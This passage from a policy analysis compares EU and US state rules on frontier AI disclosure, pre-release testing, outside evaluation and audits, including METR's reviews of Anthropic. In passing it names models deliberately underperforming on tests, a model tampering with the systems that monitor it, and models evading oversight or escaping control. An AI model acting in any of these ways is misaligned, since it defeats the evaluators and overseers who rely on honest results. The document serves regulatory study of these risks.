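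The AI Office can also request records beyond the report, such as detailed descriptions of the architecture, the evaluations and the safeguards. Signatories must keep these records for at least ten years after release. They must also be able to reconstruct their key risk decisions, though they need not store the evidence in one place.

### When the public sees any of it

Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, signatories publish summaries of their framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The measure does not define when publication is necessary, and the signatory makes the first judgement. One company could decide that outside researchers need the results to find mistakes, while another could decide that publication would add nothing because it has already told the AI Office everything.

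A signatory that publishes a summary of its model report must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It does not have to publish a summary if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already passed a full assessment.

### The ten topics of a state framework

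California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of SB 53 that covers documents, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches:

1. building national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and assessing models against them;
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
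4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new transparency report;
7. securing unreleased model weights against theft or tampering, including by insiders;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
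9. running internal governance that makes sure all this happens;
10. managing the risks of its own internal use of models, including a model that gets around oversight.

The topics resemble those of the EU framework, but the company decides how much detail to give. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

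The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten topics but, unlike California's law, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. METR reads this as a requirement for a more detailed framework than California's. The Act does not define how much detail is enough, and the wording is untested because the Act is not yet in force. The wording should at least make a bare statement such as "we use outside experts where appropriate" harder to defend in New York than in California.

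New York also requires a disclosure statement about the company, not its models. The statement gives the developer's business names, addresses and three contacts. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded developer, the threshold is 50%. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. Illinois requires annual renewal, according to METR.

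### The transparency report

The transparency report covers a single model. The basic version, which smaller frontier developers must also provide, includes the developer's website, a way for people to contact the developer, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A substantially modified version of an existing model requires a new report.

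Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their framework. The engrossed text of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires these summaries to be machine-readable, so that software can collect and compare them.

A developer can satisfy these requirements with a system card or model card, which many AI companies already published with new models before any law required it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that legislators made the reports simpler than those required by SB 1047 and removed that bill's requirements to disclose testing details.

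An invented case shows the difference from the EU model report. A large developer has tested whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The middle column below gives entries that would arguably meet the Californian wording, and the right-hand column shows what the developer would have to give the AI Office as a signatory.

| Item in the state report | A brief system card entry | The EU model report on the same point |
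|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | "Biologists tested whether the model could guide a novice." | The tasks, the scoring, and how testers drew out the model's full ability |
| Results | "The model stayed below our threshold." | All relevant results, human comparisons where applicable, and at least five random samples per evaluation |
| Outside evaluators | "An outside laboratory ran some of the tests." | Any available outside reports, the reasons for choosing the laboratory, and the access and resources it had |
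| Other steps under the framework | "Our safety committee approved the release." | How the company made the decision, why the risk is acceptable, the safety margin, and what would invalidate the conclusion |

A reader of this system card would learn that the company ran a test and that the model passed, but not how hard the test was, how close the result was to the threshold, or how much time the biologists had. Developers can publish much more, but the law does not require them to.

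The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine draws the same contrast in *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025), between California's public reports and the EU Act's disclosures directly to regulators. The contrast is right for safety documents, but it leaves out the EU's public training-content summary, which has no equivalent in SB 53, and one confidential Californian document.

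### Summaries of internal use

Companies often use a new model themselves before they release it, for example to write code or help develop the next model. No transparency report is due during this time. SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring large frontier developers to send the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

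The default interval is three months. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule and only has to inform the office in writing, while in New York the state office must agree to the alternative.

The public cannot read these internal-use summaries. California's SB 53, according to the text in AGORA, limits access to staff with a specific need to know and exempts the summaries from the California Public Records Act. New York also exempts them from public disclosure but expressly allows its office to pass them to other government bodies. California's clause on passing reports to other authorities covers incident reports and reports from employees, but does not mention these summaries.

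The duty to send a summary of "any assessment" has a weakness, because the clause does not itself set how often the developer must carry one out. A company that promises quarterly assessments in its framework will have something to send every quarter, but a company may have little to report if its framework is vague about timing.

Even so, state officials may hear about a model before the AI Office receives the model report, which is due only at market release. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. But if the company uses a model in-house for six months before release, the AI Office may not read about that use in a model report until the six months are over, unless the use itself counts as placing the model on the market.

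### Redactions and false statements

A frontier developer can redact parts of its published framework or transparency report where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York and the engrossed Illinois text have the same rule.

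A company might replace the name of a pathogen in a test description with a note saying that the name could help an attacker. Readers would still know what kind of information was missing and could judge whether the reason was plausible. The law firm ZwillGen, in *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), warns companies against redacting so much that the disclosure no longer serves its purpose.

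EU signatories can withhold less from the AI Office than from the public. They give the Office the framework unredacted, and they can redact the model report only where national security law requires it. Measure 10.2 lets them leave material out of a published summary without explaining what they removed.

The state laws also ban all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own framework. The wording is not limited to the required documents, so it appears to cover blog posts and executives' interviews as well.

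A developer does not break the law with a statement that it made in good faith and that was reasonable at the time. A company is probably protected if it reports that its model failed a weapons test and researchers later find a flaw in the test, but it is not protected if it reports an outside evaluation that never took place. The ban makes short public reports more valuable, because even a brief claim that the model is below the threshold exposes the company to a penalty if the claim was knowingly untrue. The ban does little about reports that are accurate but uninformative.

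### The trade-secret objection

Developers have reason to object to writing so much down for other people. Their choice of data, architecture and training method came from expensive research, and a competitor that obtained these details could avoid much of that expense.

The EU rules protect ordinary technical documentation fairly well. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of a request and can ask only for the items it strictly needs. Article 78 obliges the officials who receive the information to keep it confidential and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. Companies that build on the model include the provider's most likely competitors, and they receive only ranges or nothing for the most sensitive fields of the documentation.

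The objection is stronger when applied to the model report. Signatories send it for every new systemic-risk model without waiting for a request, and it includes their plans for the next six months. They must also describe new architectures that make training much more efficient, where these are relevant to how risks are changing. Over time the AI Office will hold such information about most of the leading developers in one place, which makes it an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service, and the officials' duty of confidentiality does not prevent theft.

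The states avoid most of this danger because they collect so little, and the unredacted framework stays with the company. As a result, officials may know no more than the public does when they judge whether a redaction was justified. According to ZwillGen, the bill New York's legislators passed in 2025 would have given state officials the unredacted safety protocols on request. The redaction clause that replaced that provision in 2026 only requires the company to keep the unredacted versions.

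## What must be tested before a model is released?

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". As part of the evaluation, the provider must conduct and document adversarial testing. The article specifies no other kind of test and sets no score for the model to reach. US state law leaves even more to the company. In California, a large frontier developer assesses catastrophic risk as its own safety framework describes, then publishes a summary of the results.

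"Standardised" and "state of the art" conflict because the newest testing methods are usually not yet standardised, and no harmonised standard exists to resolve the conflict. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what providers already accept as best practice, so a test that every developer runs may not be sufficient.

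CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called this chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models (CSET, 2025). The chapter sets out in detail how good the testing must be, but developers still choose which tests to run.

### Which risks a signatory has to look for

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment at least once before it places a systemic-risk model on the market. Under Commitment 2, it starts by identifying the risks. Four of them are compulsory for every such model:

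- **CBRN weapons:** the model makes them much easier to produce or use, or makes an attack much more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws and writing the code to exploit them.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

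The company must also identify other risks itself and list them under five headings (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole), using examples such as public mental health, child sexual abuse material and concentration of power. A risk counts as systemic if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on the model. A company whose model powers a popular companion chatbot might conclude that harm to users' mental health qualifies, and would then have to analyse it too.

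For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. A biologist can describe the steps from a question about a pathogen to an outbreak, but it is harder to say when a persuasive chatbot starts to distort an election. Signatories have discussed this problem with the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce, which the Office chairs. The taskforce's third meeting covered how to identify manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

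### From test results to an estimate of harm

Commitment 3 covers the analysis. The company first gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as research literature, records of past incidents and interviews with experts. It uses this information to design the evaluations. These include sets of questions with known answers and human uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model. For secret subjects such as nuclear weapons design, testers can use substitute questions that do not expose classified material. The company must also do some open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model without a fixed list of tasks, because testing from a fixed list can reveal only the abilities that someone thought to include.

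Test scores alone are not enough to estimate risk. If a model answers 80% of a set of virology questions correctly, for example, evaluators still don't know how likely anyone is to use it in an attack. The Code therefore requires risk modelling, which traces how an ability could lead to harm, and then an estimate of the harm's probability and severity.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds each year is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. If the model triples each group's chance, that rises to 1 − 0.997^10, or about 3%. Uplift studies can help estimate how much the model raises each group's chance, but the number of groups and their starting chance are largely guesswork. The Code accepts ratings in words as well as numbers, which is sensible because a precise percentage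 based on guesses can look more reliable than it is.

### Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

Under Commitment 4, the company compares its findings with the systemic risk tiers in its framework. It must use tiers for the four compulsory risks, but it can use other criteria for a risk it identified itself if tiers do not suit that risk. METR (2025) published a sample framework that companies can adapt. It is based mainly on the Code and written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer.

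Tiers work best when the company sets them before it knows the evaluation results. The Code only partly ensures this. A company must approve its framework at least two weeks before it releases the model, while the Code suggests allowing about four weeks for most evaluations. A company writing its first framework could therefore see some results before it sets the tiers. Later changes are easier to spot because every update needs a changelog.

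The Code requires the company's safety margin to be "appropriate" but sets no minimum size. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment and for flaws in the tests and safeguards.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it has not, or if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

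### How good the tests must be

Appendix 3 of the Code sets the quality requirements for evaluations in the full assessment. They must have:

- internal validity, meaning that the result is accurate for the test itself (the sample is large enough, for instance, and the answers were not in the training data);
- external validity, meaning that the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test;
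- reproducibility, meaning that others could obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

Testers must also draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. A model that fails a task with a one-line prompt may succeed with better instructions, more time to reason, a web browser or some extra training. The Code requires testers to at least match the effort of people who might misuse the model, and to give it the tools it is likely to have in real products. They must also minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms, which matters more as models get better at recognising tests.

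The number of attempts alone can change a result considerably. If a model solves a task in 20% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it succeeds at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. An attacker who can check each answer needs only one success. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had reported about their testing with this part of the Code. It found examples of both practices: flexible limits on how much text a model could generate in cyber tests, and "pass@5" scores, which count a success in any of five attempts, in CBRN tests.

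If the decision to release a model depends on its safeguards, the company must also test those safeguards. The tests include attempts to break them, for example with jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's restrictions) or by retraining the model to stop refusing requests.

The evaluation team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Examples of suitable qualifications include a doctorate or three years of relevant work. The team must have adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, its internal signals, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Testing that version shows what an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards. The company must protect it during the tests because it would be unusually valuable to a thief.

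The testing team needs enough computing power, staff and engineering support to repeat tests and check them for faults. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 hacking tasks, but a software bug made 25 of the tasks impossible. Its score on the valid tasks is 30 out of 75, or 40%. A company that did not inspect the failures would report 30%, which is a quarter too low.

The time needed for testing is the part of these Code requirements that conflicts most directly with commercial pressure. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time to design, run and analyse evaluations for most risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum, so a company could justify a shorter period for a familiar test or need a longer one for a new test. The same standard of access and time applies to the outside evaluators that signatories must normally use.

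### The lighter route for similar models

Developers often follow a large model with smaller, cheaper versions, and repeating every check for each of them would add little. The Code therefore has a lighter route for a "similarly safe or safer model". The company compares the new model with a reference model and must meet three conditions:

1. It cannot reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
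2. The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The company can ignore a small increase if it does not materially raise the risk.
3. The company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

The reference model must be one that the company knows well, normally one of its own, and the company must have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The model must also have passed a full assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter on 10 July 2025. Allowing older models is a weak point, because they can serve as references without having gone through the Code's full process.

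The comparison applies to each risk separately. If a small model can browse the web but its larger reference model could not, the small model might count as similarly safe for biological weapons but not for cyber offence.

A company whose model qualifies must still identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison in its model report. It can skip the outside evaluators and the public summary, and if the model qualifies on every identified risk, it can also skip the six-monthly report updates. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts it skipped. A developer releasing its most capable model yet can rarely use this route, because that model will probably score higher than the reference model on some of the benchmarks.

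### What state law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) centres testing on catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a single incident involving CBRN weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or crimes, or loss of control will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

The definition covers risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from releasing it. It excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It also excludes harm that the model caused together with other software if the model did not contribute materially to that harm.

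The threshold applies to a "single incident". If a model committed 1,000 separate frauds worth $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. A developer could leave these frauds out of its assessment unless they counted together as one incident. Under the Code, a signatory would have to consider whether the combined harm was a systemic risk.

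No state law prescribes a test or a passing score. According to Stanford Law School's gap analysis, SB 53 does not require red teaming (adversarial testing by people acting as attackers). Adversarial testing is the only kind of test the AI Act specifically requires.

It is less clear whether the state laws require any assessment. An analysis for the California Legislature describes SB 53 as making developers explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risk, which suggests that a company could answer that it does not. METR argues that Illinois's law does make assessments compulsory, because developers must disclose them and their results. METR's reading is stronger, because a company that ran no assessments could hardly describe how it assesses its thresholds, and all three laws have the same wording on this point. But even on METR's reading, one weak test per risk might be enough if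 the developer promised nothing more in its framework.

In all three states, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold has no duty to assess catastrophic risk or report results.

### Does any of these laws forbid release?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks from general-purpose models. It does not explicitly ban dangerous models, and the Act does not require providers to get approval before release. Measure 4.2 of the Code comes closest to a ban, but it binds only signatories and applies only if the company itself finds the risk unacceptable.

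Stanford Law School points out that SB 53 does not prohibit deployment. However, a company can create its own prohibition by promising in its framework not to release a model that crosses a certain threshold.

From 2027, New York and Illinois will bar large frontier developers from deploying a frontier model unless they have a disclosure statement on file. The statement is about the company rather than the model, so a developer with a valid statement can still release an alarming model.

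Whether a model's release is restricted depends largely on the developer, as the case of Anthropic's Mythos model shows. CSIS reports that the model could find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own, and that Anthropic restricted its release in April 2026. The Code includes restricting access among the responses in Measure 4.2, and gives limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safeguard. SB 53 would have required the restriction only if Anthropic's own framework did.

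A restricted release can still count as deployment under SB 53, because the model reaches third parties. The exception is access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Giving a laboratory access to measure a model's hacking ability would therefore not trigger the transparency report. Giving a bank access to look for flaws in its own software would, because the bank would be using the model rather than evaluating it.

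### One evaluation under each regime

None of the laws sets a threshold, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer runs a human uplift study on biological weapons. Thirty novices each use only web search to write a plan for producing a dangerous pathogen. Another thirty do the same task with web search and a version of the model without safeguards. Experts mark the plans out of 100. Under the developer's framework, the model reaches a dangerous tier if it raises the average mark by 25 points or more.

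The web-only group averages 25 points and the group with the model averages 43, so the gain is 18 points, below the 25-point threshold. State law excludes information that people can already find in substantially similar form. The comparison also suits that rule, because the web-only group shows roughly how well a novice can do using only public sources.

But the sample is small. If the marks in each group have a standard deviation of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point gain is about 8 to 28 points. The threshold lies inside that range, so the study does not rule out that the model reaches the tier. With 120 people in each group and the same averages, the range would narrow to about 13 to 23 points, which would exclude the threshold.

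Suppose the developer has signed the Code and uses a safety margin of 10 points, so it acts on any gain of 15 or more. It must treat the 18-point gain as too high. It adds filters for dangerous biology questions, trains the model to refuse them, and repeats the study with testers who are skilled at jailbreaks. The gain falls to 4 points, and the developer decides to release the model.

| Developer | Must it run this study? | Could it release the model after the first result, without new safeguards? |
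|---|---|---|
| EU, signatory of the Code | It must evaluate biological risk to the standard in Appendix 3, and an uplift study is one accepted method | No, because 18 points is within its own safety margin |
| EU, not a signatory | It must evaluate the model and test it adversarially, by methods it can defend to the Commission | Only if it can show that it has met Article 55 in another way |
| Large frontier developer under state law | Only if its framework commits it to such a study | Yes, if its framework sets the line at 25 points with no margin |
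| Smaller frontier developer under state law | No | Yes |

The large developer covered by state law would publish a summary of the assessment and its result. It might write that the model "remained below our threshold". The average gain supports that statement, but the confidence interval does not, and a prosecutor could argue that omitting the uncertainty was misleading. The developer would answer that it reported in good faith what its framework required it to measure.

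A developer that works in both markets would probably run the study once, to the Code's standard. If it copied the 10-point margin into its Californian framework, it would have to comply with it there too.

### Testing before internal use

Some risks begin before release, while only the developer is using the model. For instance, a model that writes code for its developer could tamper with the systems that monitor it. Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use.

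The Code deals with this period mainly through "lighter-touch" evaluations, which do not have to meet the standards of Appendix 3. The company runs them at trigger points it sets in its framework. For example, it might run an automated set of hacking tasks each time training compute doubles, and again before it gives all its engineers access. If the results are worrying, the company may have to do a broader assessment or go through the full process.

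Measure 4.2 allows development and use to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but the full assessment is not required until the model is about to go on the market. The Code does not specify how much evidence a company needs to judge the risks acceptable before then.

SB 53 addresses the decision to use a model in-house more directly, because a developer's framework must cover its review before using a model "extensively" in-house. The law does not define "extensively", so one company could apply the word to a trial with 50 engineers, and another could wait until the model was doing a large part of its research.

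### Retesting after a change

A model's risk can change after release even if its weights stay the same. The developer may connect it to new tools or let it reason for longer, or outsiders may find a better way to draw out its abilities. Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, if the developer has reason to believe that any such change has materially undermined the case for release, it must repeat the full assessment and update its model report, though it can reuse any parts that are still valid. Serious incidents and near misses involving a similar model, including another developer's, can also be grounds for repeating the assessment.

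A company has a "reasonable amount of time" to do this when the cause lies outside the company. Signatories must also monitor released models for signs of new risk. At the Signatory Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how data on real-world use could complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

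In the states, a developer's framework largely determines which changes are substantial enough to need a new transparency report. A major round of extra training would probably qualify. It is less clear whether adding a web browser and using ten times as much computing power per answer, with the same weights, would count as modifying the model, though that change could matter more for a cyberattack.

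## Must anyone outside the company check the work?

No EU or US law in force in December 2026 makes a developer hire an outsider to check its safety work on a frontier model. Signatories of the Code of Practice have agreed to use outside evaluators in most cases, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

The Code calls for external evaluations, in which outsiders test the model. The Illinois law calls for compliance audits, in which outsiders examine the company's records and question its staff to check whether it did what it promised.

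A company can pass an audit and still fail an outside evaluation. In the invented uplift study described earlier, the model raised novices' marks by 18 points, below the developer's threshold of 25. An auditor would confirm that the developer ran the study, applied its threshold and reported the result. An outside evaluator who was better at drawing out the model's abilities might measure a gain of 30 points, which would exceed the threshold even though the auditor's report was correct.

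| Who is covered | Outside evaluation of the model | Outside audit of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the EU Code | Expected for each systemic risk, with two exceptions | "As appropriate" |
| EU providers that have not signed | Not expressly required | Not required |
| Large frontier developers in California and New York | Must disclose how far outsiders took part | Not required |
| Large frontier developers in Illinois | Must disclose how far outsiders took part | Every year from 2028 |

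### When the Code expects an outside evaluator

Under Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators, as well as its own staff, test its model. The duty applies to each systemic risk, so an outside laboratory's test of the model's knowledge of pathogens does not meet the duty for cyber offence.

The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The company may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' tests without permission, because it could otherwise learn the questions and train its next model to do badly on them.

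A signatory is exempt from using outside evaluators for a risk on which its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. It is also exempt if it searched early and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days.

A company that uses the second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It might, for instance, widen a 10-point safety margin to 15. It must also justify the exception in its model report. But Appendix 3.5 sets no minimum pay or contract terms for the search, so a company could make an offer that few good evaluators would accept and then report that it found none.

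The exception exists because evaluators are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, reported that few organisations could assess frontier models rigorously and securely. The chapter's lead drafters assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. If ten providers each released two models a year that needed the full process, the four compulsory risks alone would require 80 outside evaluations a year (10 × 2 × 4), though one organisation could do several of them.

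### Outside testing after release

Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model already on the market, unless it is similarly safe. This access includes the most capable version on sale, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants.

The Code protects these evaluators more than the ones who test before release. A signatory may not take legal or technical action against them for their testing or for publishing what they find, as long as they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing personal data. The signatory may normally delay publication for up to 30 business days after it learns of the findings, and for longer only in exceptional cases, for example if disclosure would materially increase the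 risk.

The Code's nearest equivalent to an audit is in Commitment 8. A signatory must give its board, or a similar body, assurance that its risk management is adequate. The assurance must come from inside the company and, "as appropriate", from outside it, so a company can argue that its own audit department is enough.

None of this binds providers that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, but the AI Office has the power to evaluate their models itself.

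### Disclosure in the states

In California and New York, a large frontier developer only has to disclose its approach to using third-party evaluators and, for each new model, how much they were involved. A developer that used none appears to meet the second requirement by saying so, unless its framework promised outside evaluations.

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have mandated audits, supporters of stricter rules tried to add an audit requirement to SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Neither final law included the requirement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) blames its removal from the New York bill on months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence".

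Illinois kept its audit clause despite opposition from three technology trade groups: NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies most likely to be audited, endorsed the bill.

### What the Illinois audit covers

Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act. This duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

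Section 10 covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal use, the ban on false statements and the rules on redaction. Under the text, the audit covers less than the whole Act, although the law firm Cooley describes it as covering compliance with all of it. The duties to report incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would review incidents mainly as part of the framework, which must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them.

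**Independence and pay.** The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer can pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The developer chooses the auditor, and Section 10 does not require it to change auditors periodically, so an auditor that wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that earns consulting fees from the developer could audit it.

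The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and must have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists.

The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer can impose security rules, including rules that require the auditor to read documents on its premises or that restrict note-taking and copying.

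In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend any improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The report lists the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kinds of information they reviewed, and the lead auditor signs it.

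Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a redacted copy and a broad summary of the findings on its website, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

The developer redacts the report, on the same grounds and with the same duty to explain as for its other documents. DLA Piper points out that the Act gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. The company under audit therefore ordinarily decides which parts of the findings the state can read. Legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain unredacted reports sometimes, because the Act exempts any that the state holds from public-records requests.

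### A check on procedure

The Illinois auditor does not have to test any models. If a developer sets its threshold for biological weapons far too high but follows its framework exactly, the auditor should find that the developer has complied.

Cooley takes a broader view and says that AI audits involve substantiating judgements about model safety and showing that safeguards work. That could be true of some frameworks, but how much an audit can reveal about safety depends on how specific the developer's promises are. If a developer has promised to release a model only after its filters block 99% of dangerous requests in a test, the auditor has to look at the test results. If it has promised only to "review" its filters before release, the auditor may need only the minutes of a meeting.

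The NYU center makes the same point about existing frameworks. It quotes a developer's statement that "we may also solicit external expert input", and no auditor could find that the company had broken such a commitment. An annual audit could even encourage this kind of language, since a company is less likely to fail an audit if its commitments are vague.

### Should outside checks be compulsory?

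The main argument for requiring outside review is that companies should not be the judges of their own models. A developer that has spent heavily on a model loses money if it concludes that the model is too dangerous to release, and it decides which tests to run and how to interpret them. When outside review is voluntary, the developer also chooses the reviewer, sets the terms and can end the review.

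Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that outsiders can find problems. METR (2026) concluded that the February 2026 report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with imprecise questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR was more favourable to the August report. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An Illinois-style audit might not have caught either problem, because both concerned the quality of the company's reasoning.

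The trade groups argued that the Illinois mandate was premature because there were no certified auditors, established audit methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU center replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, that demand will create expertise, and that checking a company against its own framework does not require agreement on what makes a model safe. This reply answers the objection about standards fairly well but is less convincing on methods, because two competent auditors could still disagree about what "substantially complied" means for a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards. The center suggests that the state agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

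In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) values third-party review but worries that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse". She argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could prove or disprove. Her objection applies more to external evaluations than to the Illinois audit, which checks something simpler. Still, the public would learn little from a clean audit about whether a system might try to escape.

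Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. A hypothetical $2 million audit would cost a developer at the $500 million threshold 0.4% of its annual revenue. Qualified people's time is harder to replace than money, and the specialists who audit paperwork in Illinois may also be the ones signatories need for model evaluations in Europe.

Security is a more serious concern, because every outsider with access gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Reviewing documents on the developer's premises, as Illinois permits, reduces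 this danger because the auditor takes little material away.

Legislators elsewhere are considering ways to regulate the auditors. DLA Piper reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. A new Virginia law requires a study of a similar system.

### METR's access to Anthropic

The most extensive outside review so far took place under a voluntary agreement. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". It said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic linked the change partly to the White House accord it had signed, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

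METR was studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent just over 11 weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. That is about 28 person-weeks for one question at one company. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models free for the work.

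METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said the redactions covered confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

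METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they must trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR says had several plausible readings.

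An earlier review had weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication altogether. Even so, Anthropic redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions, probably because the reviewers had seen much less. Deeper access gives an evaluator better evidence, but more of that evidence will be too sensitive to publish.

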